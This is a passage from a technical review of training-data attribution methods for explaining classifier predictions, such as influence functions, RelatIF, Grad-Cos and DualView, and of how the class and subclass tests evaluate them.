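The Fisher kernel has the same form with $F$ in place of $H$. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it for explanation in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* and pointed out its close connection with influence functions. Linear softmax regression is a classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's numbers and turns the scores into probabilities. For this classifier, $F$ and $H$ are equal, so the influence function and the Fisher kernel should rank examples identically. Hanawa and colleagues nevertheless report quite different success rates for the two on such models, and the difference must come from how they computed or inverted the matrices.

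RelatIF is a correction to the influence function. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, noticed that influence functions often select outliers and mislabelled examples, which affect the whole model and not just the prediction at hand. They ask which example changes the test loss most when its weight changes, subject to a limit on the expected squared change in the model's losses generally. Changing an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the test loss by $\varepsilon \langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g \rangle$ in size, and the limit allows $\varepsilon$ to be at most $\delta / \sqrt{\langle g, H^{-1} g \rangle}$ for some constant $\delta$. (Strictly, this version of the derivation uses $F$, which approximates $H$ when the model fits the data well.) The largest possible effect is then proportional to

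$$\frac{|\langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g \rangle|}{\sqrt{\langle g, H^{-1} g \rangle}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g_{\text{test}} \rangle}$, which is the same for all candidates, turns this into the absolute value of the cosine in the table. Hanawa and colleagues drop the absolute value so that examples which harm the prediction rank low. A second version of RelatIF instead limits the change in the parameters and divides the influence by $\lVert H^{-1} g \rVert$.

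Khanna and colleagues use the Fisher kernel in a procedure that selects a set of training examples. With one test input and one example to select, the procedure maximises $\langle g_{\text{test}}, F^{-1} g \rangle^2 / \langle g, F^{-1} g \rangle$, which is the square of the RelatIF expression with $F$ in place of $H$. Hanawa and colleagues test the kernel without dividing by $\langle g, F^{-1} g \rangle$, so any failures that long vectors cause in their Fisher kernel metric aren't evidence against the original procedure.

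Some related metrics use only the last hidden layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, show that if training penalises large last-layer weights and reaches a stationary point, the network's score for a class is exactly a sum of contributions from the training examples. Each contribution is the dot product of the last-layer activations of the training example and the input being classified, multiplied by a weight. The weight is positive for examples labelled with that class, negative for the rest, and larger in magnitude for examples the model fits badly. Yolcu and colleagues keep the dot product but take the weights from a support vector machine, which gives nonzero weights only to examples near the class boundaries. The cosine between contribution vectors in *NObSP* doesn't use the training example's label. On photographs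 in 200 classes, an average of 71% of the nearest neighbours under this metric were labelled with the predicted class, compared with 65% for raw activations.

### How a long vector beats a well-aligned one

Grad-Dot is a dot product by definition, with $\phi(z) = g$. The influence function and the Fisher kernel are dot products as well. Because $H$ is symmetric,

$$\langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g \rangle = \langle H^{-1/2} g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1/2} g \rangle,$$

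so $\phi(z) = H^{-1/2} g$ gives the influence function, and $\phi(z) = F^{-1/2} g$ gives the Fisher kernel in the same way. The square root requires a loss that curves upward in every direction. When it doesn't, researchers usually add a small positive number to the diagonal of $H$ before inverting it.

Everything true of dot products therefore applies to all three. Let $u$ represent the test input, $a$ a training example that would make a good explanation and $b$ one that would make a bad one. The metric prefers $b$ when $\langle u, a \rangle < \langle u, b \rangle$. Dividing both sides by $\lVert u \rVert$ gives

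$$\lVert a \rVert \cos(u, a) < \lVert b \rVert \cos(u, b).$$

A cosine is never more than 1, so $b$ is certain to win whenever

$$\lVert a \rVert < \lVert b \rVert \cos(u, b).$$

Hanawa and colleagues use this condition, which doesn't depend on the direction of $a$, to explain why dot products fail. If $b$ has a cosine of only 0.1 with the test input but is more than ten times as long as $a$, then $b$ has the larger dot product even if $a$ points in exactly the same direction as the test input.

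Suppose a new cat has the vector (1, 0). The training set contains another cat at (0.9, 0.1) and an atypical frog at (3, 6).

| Training example | Dot product | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Frog (3, 6) | 3 | 0.45 | 40 |

Only the dot product picks the frog. The frog's length is about 6.7, and multiplying it by the cosine gives 3, so no cat vector shorter than 3 could have a larger dot product with the test vector. The test vector's length cancels out of this comparison, so the frog would also be chosen over a rival as short as the training cat for any test vector within about 82 degrees of the frog's direction. One long vector can therefore become the explanation for many unrelated inputs, which makes it a hub.

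Gradients make the problem worse because their lengths vary widely. In linear softmax regression, the length of a gradient is the length of the input multiplied by the length of the prediction error. With two classes, an example whose label has a predicted probability of 0.01 has an error 99 times as long as one whose label has a probability of 0.99. If the inputs are equally long, the badly fitted example needs a cosine of only about 0.01 with the test gradient to score higher than any well-fitted one. Badly fitted examples are often mislabelled or strange. They are useful to a developer cleaning the data, but hardly anyone else would want one as the reason for a prediction.

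The results in *RelatIF* match this account. With a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Barshan and colleagues used each method to find the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions returned 2,279 different images, whose labels had an average predicted probability of 0.43. RelatIF returned 8,336, with an average of 0.93. In a network that classifies surnames by language, influence functions explained the classification of "Vasyukov" as Russian with six Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. RelatIF also returned six Russian names, but these all ended in "kov" and the network had classified them correctly.

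The obvious repair is to normalise the vectors. Hanawa and colleagues try this by replacing the dot product with cosine or squared distance while keeping the same $\phi$. With cosine, the influence function becomes RelatIF and Grad-Dot becomes Grad-Cos. The modified metrics generally scored better, but gradient length carries information. If the model already fits a training example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and a real training step on it would change almost nothing. Grad-Cos can still rank that example first because it rescales all the gradients to the same length. It therefore describes a hypothetical step rather than a real one, and normalising may make explanations more plausible but somewhat less faithful.

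RelatIF, at least, seems to give up little influence on the loss. Barshan and colleagues removed the top training example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained a logistic regression model each time. Removing the influence function's choice raised the loss on the digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for RelatIF's choice, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Removing the influence function's choices changed the parameters about ten times as much.

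### Why Grad-Cos favours the predicted class

Ignoring length doesn't explain why Grad-Cos should find the right class. For linear softmax regression, Hanawa and colleagues derive the reason exactly. The model has a weight vector $w_c$ for each of $C$ classes, and it gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\langle w_c, x \rangle}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle w_k, x \rangle}}.$$

The loss for an example with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Differentiating it with respect to $w_c$ gives $r_c x$, where the residual $r_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ minus the correct value, which is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The full gradient consists of $C$ copies of the input, each multiplied by one entry of the residual vector $r$. The dot product of two gradients is therefore

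$$\langle g_{\text{test}}, g \rangle = \sum_{c=1}^{C} r^{\text{test}}_c \, r_c \, \langle x_{\text{test}}, x \rangle = \langle r^{\text{test}}, r \rangle \, \langle x_{\text{test}}, x \rangle.$$

The length of each gradient factorises in the same way, into $\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert$. Dividing by both lengths gives

$$R_{\text{GC}}(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \cos(r^{\text{test}}, r) \, \cos(x_{\text{test}}, x).$$

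The second factor is the cosine of the raw inputs. The first, the cosine of the residuals, depends on the labels. An example's residual is negative at its own label, where the probability is below 1, and positive everywhere else. If two examples have the same label, their residuals have the same sign in every position, so the residual cosine is positive. If their labels differ, the residuals have opposite signs at both labels, which lowers the cosine and often makes it negative.

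The gap in residual cosine between same-label and different-label pairs depends on the number of classes and on how the model spreads its errors. If the model divides the leftover probability evenly among the wrong classes, the residual cosine is 1 for two items with the same label and $-1/(C-1)$ for two with different labels, or about −0.11 with ten classes. Uneven errors can remove the gap. Suppose the model gives a cat photograph 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and a frog photograph 0.8 for "frog" and 0.2 for "dog". Both residuals are positive at "dog", and their cosine is 0.5. A second cat with 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog" also has a residual cosine of 0.5 with the first. Sharing a label then gives the second cat no advantage over the frog, and their ranking depends on the input cosine.

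### With two classes, only the label matters

The subclass test always uses two classes, because Hanawa and colleagues merge the original ones into A and B. The factorisation then becomes much simpler. If the model gives an example's label the probability $p$, the residual is $-(1-p)$ at the label and $1-p$ at the other class. Every residual therefore lies on the same line, and only its direction depends on the label. The cosine of two residuals is exactly +1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ:

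$$R_{\text{GC}}(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \begin{cases} \phantom{-}\cos(x_{\text{test}}, x) & \text{if } y = \hat{y}_{\text{test}}, \\ -\cos(x_{\text{test}}, x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If class A contains cats and ships, the residual factor is +1 for every cat and ship when the prediction is A, so it carries no information about subclasses. Hanawa and colleagues found that ranking by the residual cosine alone gave a subclass success rate around chance. They infer that finding the subclass requires the rest of the gradient. For the linear model, the rest of the gradient is the input.

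When no input has negative entries, as with pixel brightness, the input cosine can't be negative. Grad-Cos then gives every example from the predicted class a score of at least zero and every example from the other class a score of at most zero, so it is the input cosine with the other class filtered out. It can't do worse than the input cosine on the subclass test, because if the input cosine picks an example of the right subclass, that example belongs to the predicted class and Grad-Cos picks it too. Grad-Cos can do better only where the input cosine picks an example from the other class.

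This formula depends on the trained model's weights only through the label they predict. Two linear models could rely on completely different pixels, and Grad-Cos would give the same explanation for both whenever their predictions agreed. The random cat that accompanies every prediction of "animal" also depends on the model only through its predicted label, so a good subclass score needs to involve little of the model's reasoning. This limited dependence can also make the randomisation test misleading. If a random two-class model replaced the trained one, the ranking of training examples would stay identical where the prediction stayed the same and reverse exactly where it changed. Averaged over many inputs, these correlations of +1 and −1 could cancel to nearly zero and be mistaken for evidence that the explanations depend on more than the predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues ran the test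 on models with four or more classes, so their results avoid this problem.

Length still causes problems for Grad-Dot in the two-class case, though it can't change the class. The score is the same sign multiplied by $2(1-p_{\text{test}})(1-p)\langle x_{\text{test}}, x \rangle$. With non-negative inputs, Grad-Dot also stays within the predicted class, but within that class it gives higher scores to large inputs that the model fits badly, whatever their subclass.

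The influence function replaces $\langle x_{\text{test}}, x \rangle$ with $\langle x_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} x \rangle$, which can change the sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and computed each training image's influence on a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the prediction and every training 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, many of the training 7s were harmful. The sign rule that makes Grad-Cos select examples from the right class is therefore a poor guide to which examples helped the model.

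### Negative inputs, bias terms and the last layer

If inputs can have negative entries, the filter may let through examples from the wrong class. For example, a test input (1, 0) has predicted class A. A training example from A at (0.5, 0.5) has an input cosine of 0.71 and keeps that score. A training example from B at (−1, 0.1) has an input cosine of about −0.995, which the minus sign for disagreeing labels turns into +0.995. This score is higher, so the explanation for A is an example labelled B that is almost the exact opposite of the input. This has some logic, since training a linear model to assign $-x$ to B also trains it to assign $x$ to A. But the example is absurd as a similar case, and it fails both tests.

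A bias term, a constant that the model adds to each class's score, makes this less likely. It acts like an extra input that always equals 1, so the relevant vectors become (1, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.1, 1). The example from A now scores 0.87 and the one from B scores 0. But if all the original inputs were ten times as large, the constant would hardly matter, and the example from B would again score higher, at 0.98 to 0.71. Hanawa and colleagues leave the bias out of their derivation, but their experimental models evidently had one, since the two-class model for a dataset with 18 features has 38 parameters (36 weights and two biases). For those models, the input cosine in the formula is the cosine of the inputs with a 1 appended to each.

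The same factorisation holds for any network whose last layer is linear, provided that the gradients cover only the weights of that layer. Its activations $h$ take the place of the input:

$$\cos(g^{\text{last}}_{\text{test}}, g^{\text{last}}) = \cos(r^{\text{test}}, r) \, \cos(h_{\text{test}}, h).$$

Gradients are often computed for the last layer only, because a full gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. Barshan and colleagues did this for their surname network. With two classes, last-layer Grad-Cos is the cosine similarity between the two examples' last hidden layer activations, multiplied by 1 if their classes match and by −1 if they differ. In many networks, the last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, which output zero instead of a negative number, and for these networks the filter works perfectly. Others, including the recurrent networks often used for text,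 can have negative activations and so can fail in the same way as a linear model with negative inputs.

### What changes in a deep network

When the gradient covers every layer, the neat separation into residuals and inputs breaks down, but the sign rule for two classes survives. Let $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ be the network's scores for the two classes before it turns them into probabilities, and let $m(x) = f_A(x) - f_B(x)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $r_A \nabla f_A + r_B \nabla f_B$. Since $r_B = -r_A$, this equals $r_A \nabla m$. The size of $r_A$ cancels in the cosine, which leaves

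$$R_{\text{GC}}(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \pm \cos\big(\nabla m(x_{\text{test}}), \nabla m(x)\big),$$

with a plus sign if the labels agree and a minus sign if they don't. Apart from the sign, this is the output-based similarity that Charpiat and colleagues recommend, applied to the difference between the two scores. Their objection to loss gradients therefore has less force here than with many classes, although a mislabelled training example will still have the wrong sign.

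Unlike the input cosine for photographs, the cosine of these gradients can be negative even when every input and activation is positive. In an ordinary fully connected network, the dot product of two such gradients is a sum over layers (leaving out the biases):

$$\langle \nabla m(x_{\text{test}}), \nabla m(x) \rangle = \sum_{l} \langle \delta^{l}_{\text{test}}, \delta^{l} \rangle \, \langle h^{l-1}_{\text{test}}, h^{l-1} \rangle.$$

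Here $h^{l-1}$ holds the activations that enter layer $l$, with $h^0 = x$, and $\delta^l$ holds, for each unit in layer $l$, how much $m$ would change if that unit's total input rose slightly. Charpiat and colleagues interpret such a sum as a comparison of all the network's activations, each weighted by its effect on the output for both items. This answers their complaint about arbitrary layer weights. But if raising a unit's input favours A for one photograph and B for the other, that unit contributes negatively to the first factor, and enough such units can make the cosine negative. The algebra then no longer guarantees that Grad-Cos stays in the predicted class.

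Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image and add up the contributions from all positions before the comparison. Two photographs of a cat can therefore match even if the cat is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

Unfortunately, gradient cosines depend on how the network stores its parameters. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights leaving it by ten doesn't change the network's output for any input, but it shrinks the gradient entries for the incoming weights by a factor of ten and increases those for the outgoing weights by the same factor. Grad-Cos can then pick a different training example to explain the same prediction. Charpiat and colleagues mention natural gradients as a remedy, since these correct for the rescaling by using the inverse Fisher matrix. The Fisher kernel includes the same correction,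 but it brings back the problem with length unless it is normalised too.

None of these formulas determines whether a cat's activations resemble those of other cats more than those of ships. Training could give every member of class A the same activations in the last hidden layer, and then last-layer Grad-Cos would have no basis for choosing the cat. Grad-Cos on the full gradient might still find it from differences in earlier layers. How well each layer distinguishes cats from ships depends on what the network learned, so it can only be determined by measuring trained networks.

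## Experiments with artificially merged classes

Hanawa and colleagues ran both tests on thirteen trained models, using six datasets. CIFAR-10 and MNIST contain images, and those in MNIST are handwritten digits in ten classes. AG News and TREC contain text. TREC consists of questions in six classes based on the type of answer, such as a place or a number. Vehicle and Segment are tables of measurements. Vehicle has 18 numbers for each vehicle and four classes, such as bus and van. Segment has 19 numbers for each patch of an image and seven classes, such as sky and window.

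The experiments used a logistic regression model (the linear softmax classifier of the previous section) and a small neural network for every dataset. For CIFAR-10 they also used MobileNetV2, a standard image network with 2.2 million parameters. The other networks have between about 1,000 and 27,000 parameters, and the training sets range from 423 vehicles to 6,000 headlines. These models and training sets are all tiny by current standards. Large models require a lot of computation because the influence function and the Fisher kernel both involve the inverse of a matrix with one row per parameter. Even an approximate inverse took too long to compute for MobileNetV2, so these two metrics and RelatIF have no results for it.

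The models in the class test learned the original labels, and those in the subclass test learned only the merged labels A and B. Each success rate is an average over ten runs of 500 test inputs, so sampling error alone is below one percentage point, though the choice of training examples adds some further error.

### Average success rates

The table gives the averages for nine of the fourteen metrics, over all the models for which Hanawa and colleagues computed them.

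| Metric | Models | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, raw inputs | 13 | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | 7 | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 7 | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 7 | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | 12 | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Grad-Dot | 13 | 0.701 | 0.403 |
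| Grad-Cos | 13 | 0.996 | 0.753 |

If the original classes are equal in size, choosing a random training example from the correct merged class would average about 0.33 on the subclass test. The influence function scores slightly lower. The Fisher kernel does about as well as choosing at random from the whole training set, which would average 0.17.

Grad-Cos clearly does best on the class test, scoring at least 0.97 for all thirteen models, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for use in practice. But the comparison with the hidden-layer metrics is uneven. The gradient for a training example depends on its label, whereas its hidden activations don't, so cosine similarity in the hidden layers ranks examples without using their labels. A designer can fix this by discarding every training example whose label differs from the prediction before ranking the rest. Any metric will then pass the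 class test on every input, and the filter can't lower a subclass score. Hanawa and colleagues report no results with such a filter, so their class test is a good reason to prefer Grad-Cos to the influence function, but not to a hidden-layer metric.

### Grad-Cos and the hidden layers

The subclass averages in the table also slightly overstate the performance of Grad-Cos relative to all-layer cosine. The Grad-Cos average of 0.753 includes the logistic regression models, but the all-layer cosine average of 0.738 covers only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. On the seven networks alone, all-layer cosine averages about 0.74 and Grad-Cos about 0.72.

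The next table gives the individual results for these networks. CNN is a convolutional network, Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and MLP is a fully connected network. The first column of numbers gives the expected score for a random pick from the correct merged class, again assuming original classes of equal size.

| Dataset and network | Random pick from merged class | Cosine, raw inputs | Cosine, all layers | Grad-Cos |
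|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| AG News, Bi-LSTM | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle, MLP | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Segment, MLP | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Hanawa and colleagues write that Grad-Cos performed best in most of their class and subclass tests. On the subclass test alone, it scores highest of the fourteen metrics for five of the thirteen models: four logistic regressions and the AG News network.

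The MobileNetV2 result fits the recommendation least well. MobileNetV2 is by far the largest network in the study and the most accurate of the three for CIFAR-10, so it is the closest to one that somebody might use in practice. All-layer cosine finds an image of the right kind for 71% of its inputs, and Grad-Cos for 54%. Even the dot product over all layers, which does badly elsewhere, reaches 68%. One network is weak evidence about large networks in general, but the study includes no other large one.

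The highest score on AG News, 0.65, is less impressive than it looks because a random pick already scores 0.5. The improvement is 30% of the distance from the random score to a perfect one. This is about the same as the 29% for Grad-Cos on the small CIFAR-10 network, where it scores 0.43 and a random pick scores 0.2.

### High scores without the model

On MNIST, cosine similarity between raw pixels, which doesn't use the network, finds an example of the same digit for 95% of inputs. Two handwritten sevens have ink in much the same places, so the subclass test on MNIST is too easy to reveal much about any metric that uses the model. On TREC, raw-input metrics do as well as Grad-Cos, presumably because questions that ask for the same kind of thing share words. On Segment, raw-input metrics do better than Grad-Cos, scoring 0.92 with cosine and 0.95 with squared distance, compared with 0.81 for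 Grad-Cos.

Across all thirteen models, raw-input cosine averages about 0.67. (Hanawa and colleagues' summary gives 0.621, which doesn't match their individual results.) So a metric that ignores the model reaches most of the best average score in the study. CIFAR-10, AG News and Vehicle are more useful for comparing metrics, because comparing raw inputs works poorly on them.

In AG News, an example chosen without using the model can look sensible. One test headline reports that some people could not take part in Google's share offering. Squared distance between raw inputs selects a headline about insiders getting rich from the same offering, while Grad-Cos selects one about Google's response to a controversy over its news service in China. Both selected headlines have the correct label, "Sci/Tech", but the one selected without the network matches the test headline more closely.

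On the AG News logistic regression, whose inputs are word counts, the input cosine scores 0.53 and Grad-Cos scores 0.72. The algebra in the previous section implies that all of this gain comes from discarding headlines in the wrong merged class.

### Ten examples at a time

The subclass test is much harder to pass when it requires ten matching examples. Grad-Cos still passes for 86% of inputs on the MNIST network and 37% on the TREC network, but only 4% on AG News. On CIFAR-10, it passes for 6% with MobileNetV2 and 1% with each of the other two models. All-layer cosine does better with MobileNetV2, but still passes for only 16% of inputs.

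By contrast, Grad-Cos scores 0.92 or more on the ten-example class test for all three CIFAR-10 models. A user who asked for ten images would therefore nearly always see ten with the right label, but usually of several kinds. For example, the explanation for a cat that the classifier put in class A might mix cats and ships.

If each of the ten examples independently had a 54% chance of matching, all ten would match for only about 0.2% of inputs, rather than 6%. Some inputs must therefore be much easier than others, with only examples of their own kind nearby, while many have a mix.

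A metric can also pass the ten-example subclass test by accident. On Vehicle, Grad-Dot passes for 39% of inputs on both models, while Grad-Cos passes for 16% on the network and 30% on the logistic regression. Yet with a single example, Grad-Dot scores only 0.47 on the network, against 0.82 for Grad-Cos. A likely reason is that Grad-Dot keeps returning the same few training examples, a problem the ten-example test is meant to expose. If those examples happen to belong to one subclass, every input from that subclass passes, even though the examples aren't specific to any of those inputs. An uneven split of the four classes could have a similar effect.

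### Repairing the metrics that failed

To find out why the dot-product metrics did so badly, Hanawa and colleagues took the small CIFAR-10 network and compared the vector lengths of all the training images with those of the images each metric selected. Very long vectors were rare, but the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected almost only images with such vectors. As expected, since long vectors tend to give large dot products, a handful of images served as explanations for many test images, whatever their class. For the headline about Google's share offering, the influence function picked a headline about "matching wits on politics", labelled "Sports".

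Replacing the dot product with squared distance or cosine often raises the subclass score substantially. On the MNIST network, the Fisher kernel's score rises from 0.19 to 0.81 with squared distance and to 0.91 with cosine. The influence function's score rises from 0.12 to 0.70 with cosine, which turns the method into RelatIF. Over the twelve models with results, the Fisher kernel averages 0.71 with cosine, up from 0.18, and Grad-Cos averages 0.77.

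On some models, the repaired metrics score higher than Grad-Cos. RelatIF does so on both Vehicle models (0.86 vs. 0.82 on the network and 0.91 vs. 0.83 on the logistic regression) and on the AG News logistic regression (0.80 vs. 0.72). So the inverse Hessian can carry useful information about subclasses once the effect of length is removed.

On CIFAR-10, though, RelatIF scores 0.15 with the small network and 0.09 with logistic regression, both below the 0.2 for a random pick from the right merged class. These scores may mean that length was not the only problem with influence functions, or they may mostly reflect an inaccurate inverse. RelatIF and the cosine version of the Fisher kernel should agree for logistic regression, but on the original CIFAR-10 classes RelatIF passes the class test for 13% of inputs and the cosine Fisher kernel for 99%. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence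 against influence functions as such.

### Outliers that explain everything

Explanations also reuse the same examples when no classes are merged. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) studied one network that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of fish and another that separates spam from ordinary text messages. They define class outliers as training examples with a high loss, which partly resemble the other class and are hard even for a person to classify. Most of the methods they tried used a few of these outliers to explain a large number of inputs.

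One of those methods was datamodels, which doesn't use gradients. It trains many models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a linear rule that predicts a model's output for a given input from which examples were in that model's subset. If outliers recur there too, they can't be caused only by multiplying long vectors. Some of them probably affect many predictions a little, so naming them is accurate as a statement about influence but useless to a person who wants to know why the model classified one photograph as it did.

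Nematov and colleagues measure this with three quantities. Relevance is the average similarity between an input and its examples, according to a separate pre-trained network. Overlap is the share of examples that two randomly chosen explanations have in common. To measure the third, which they call correctness, they planted a labelling rule in the text messages, such as "all French messages are spam", and checked that the network had learned it. They then counted how many of the examples shown for a French message were also French, whether or not those examples followed the rule. The figures below are for explanations with five examples.

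| Method | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

RelatIF gives the most similar examples and repeats examples least, but it is by far the worst at revealing the rule. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to the loss. Messages that follow or break an artificial rule are hard to fit, so RelatIF treats them as outliers and suppresses them, even though the network learned its behaviour from them. They argue that an outlier can be a good explanation for an input that is ambiguous in the same way, and that a method shouldn't remove all outliers.

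This is a fair criticism of the cosine repair, and it probably applies to Grad-Cos, which also cancels the length of the gradient, but Nematov and colleagues didn't include Grad-Cos. Their relevance score, much like the subclass test, inherently favors examples that look similar, so it can't show which kind of explanation is better.

### DualView and its successor

Yolcu and colleagues reused both tests to evaluate DualView, which weights last-layer dot products by the coefficients of a support vector machine. They compared it with older methods on MNIST, using a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10, using a version of ResNet-18. One of the older methods, which they call SIM, was proposed by Charpiat's group. It is similar to Grad-Cos, but ranks training examples by the cosine between gradients of the network's class scores instead of gradients of the loss.

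Exact SIM took more than an hour and a half for a single CIFAR-10 image, so Yolcu and colleagues shortened the gradients by random projection, which multiplies each one by a random matrix and roughly preserves the dot products. This cut the time to about 0.016 seconds per image but required 18 minutes of preparation and over five gigabytes of extra memory. DualView needed about 0.003 seconds per image, 42 seconds of preparation and 21 megabytes.

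Besides the subclass test, the comparison included two tests with altered training data. In the first, Yolcu and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels and measured how early each method's ranking reached them. In the second, they added the same mark to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the two. They then put the mark on test images from other classes and kept those that the network now assigned to the marked class. A method passed if its top-ranked example had the mark.

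| Method | Subclass test, MNIST | Subclass test, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels, MNIST | Planted mark, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM, with projections | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.108 | 0.947 |
| DualView | 0.663 | 0.486 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| Influence function | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| Representer points | 0.300 | 0.358 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| Random ranking | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

The gradient cosine has by far the best subclass scores on both datasets. Without projections, it scores 0.975 on MNIST. Its 0.841 on CIFAR-10 is far above any result Hanawa and colleagues report for that dataset. The stronger network probably accounts for part of the difference. A larger training set would also help, because with more cats to choose from, the nearest neighbour is more likely to be one of them.

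DualView and SIM have the same scores on the class test to three decimal places, 0.979 on MNIST and 0.868 on CIFAR-10. DualView's results are surprisingly low, because it should pass the test on every input. When activations aren't negative, as in ReLU networks, it gives a positive score only to training examples labelled with the predicted class. The most likely explanation is that the test compared the example's label with the input's true class instead of the predicted class. In that case, the results are the accuracies of the two networks, and neither method could have done better.

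The results in the remaining columns are a reason not to use the subclass test as an overall measure of quality. SIM is much worse than a random ranking at finding wrong labels, while the influence function is nearly perfect. This follows from their formulas, since SIM ignores how badly the network fits an example, and a bad fit is the main sign of a wrong label. The results for the planted mark are more troubling. Representer points find a marked image every time, so they identify what misled the network, yet they return the right digit for only 30% of inputs on the subclass test. SIM does well on both the planted-mark and subclass tests, so the ranking of methods isn't simply reversed between them.

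Yolcu et al. (2025), in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, renamed the method DualDA and extended the tests to AwA2, a set of animal photographs. They also changed the subclass test by merging dissimilar classes in pairs, so that the network would have to learn a separate strategy for each class, and by scoring the share of the top five examples that match. This score is less strict than requiring all five to match and more informative than checking only one. Their formula averages over all test inputs, including those the network gets wrong.

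DualDA has a setting that controls how many training examples receive any relevance. When it is set high, 0.1% of the AwA2 training images account for practically all the relevance. Yolcu and colleagues found that the subclass score improves as the explanations become less sparse, rising from 0.72 to 0.96 on MNIST and from 0.45 to 0.70 on AwA2, with little change on CIFAR-10. This makes sense because a method that can draw on only a few images per class may not have one from the right subclass.

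The baseline for these scores differs from the earlier one. If every merged class is a pair, a random example from the right merged class matches half the time. The lowest score on AwA2 is therefore no better than chance within the class, and 0.70 is modestly better. On MNIST, 0.96 is a strong result and close to SIM's score in the earlier comparison, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the groupings and scoring differ.

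On this evidence, the cosine between gradients (Grad-Cos) still finds subclasses better than the newer methods do. DualDA comes close only on the easiest dataset, and there only at its least sparse settings. The strongest rival is all-layer cosine, an older and much simpler method that needs no gradients and does slightly better than Grad-Cos on Hanawa and colleagues' networks, but neither version of the DualView comparison included it.

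DualXDA also produces heat maps, which may matter more for plausibility than its ranking does. They mark the regions of the input and the training example that make the network treat the two as alike. In one case, a network correctly labels a photograph "wolf". The training images that support the label all show wolves in grass or leaves, and the ones that count most strongly against it show foxes. The heat maps show that the foxes count against the label because of their eyes and snout, which resemble this wolf's. Without the heat maps, a viewer would have to guess the reason. Heat maps could in principle also make a frog a more reasonable explanation for a cat, by marking the eyes in both, or reveal that the network had matched the grass behind them.

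### What the merged labels hide

Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) implemented both tests, as class detection and subclass detection, in the ready-made software package *quanda*. The *Benchmarks Tutorial* for *quanda* includes an example with randomly merged MNIST digits. Users can also choose which classes to merge, such as ones that belong together.

In their own demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues merged all the cat classes in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the large ImageNet photograph collection, into one class and all the dog classes into another. This is much closer to the case of the cat and the frog than a random merger of cats with ships. Unfortunately, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, where the breeds have separate labels, so the breeds were latent only in the second round of training. When a metric is used to find a match for a Persian cat and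 the result is another Persian cat, the match might depend on distinctions that the network learned from explicit labels.

The same doubt applies to Hanawa and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. Their models classified badly when trained on only 5,000 images, so the researchers first trained them on the whole training set and then on the smaller sample. They don't specify whether the first round used the merged labels or the original ten. If it used the original ten, the networks had already learned to distinguish classes, such as cats and ships, that were later merged, and the CIFAR-10 success rates overstate what to expect for subclasses that were never labelled. The other five datasets don't have this problem.

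Most of these concerns don't undermine a comparison between metrics, because every metric uses the same network and the same candidates. Individual scores, such as 0.54 or 0.71, carry over less well to a class like "animal", since they depend on the grouping, the size of the training set and what the network learned beforehand.

In the last hidden layer of MobileNetV2, the images that cosine similarity selects depend heavily on the training labels. When the network is trained on the ten original classes, cosine similarity in that layer selects an image of the predicted class for practically every input. When it is trained on A and B, the selected image comes from the right original class for only 32% of inputs, compared with 20% for a random pick from the right merged class. Using cosine similarity over all the layers raises this to 71%. This shows that the network still distinguishes cats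 from ships elsewhere, but hardly at all in the layer it uses to make its prediction.

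## Whether a classifier keeps subclasses apart internally

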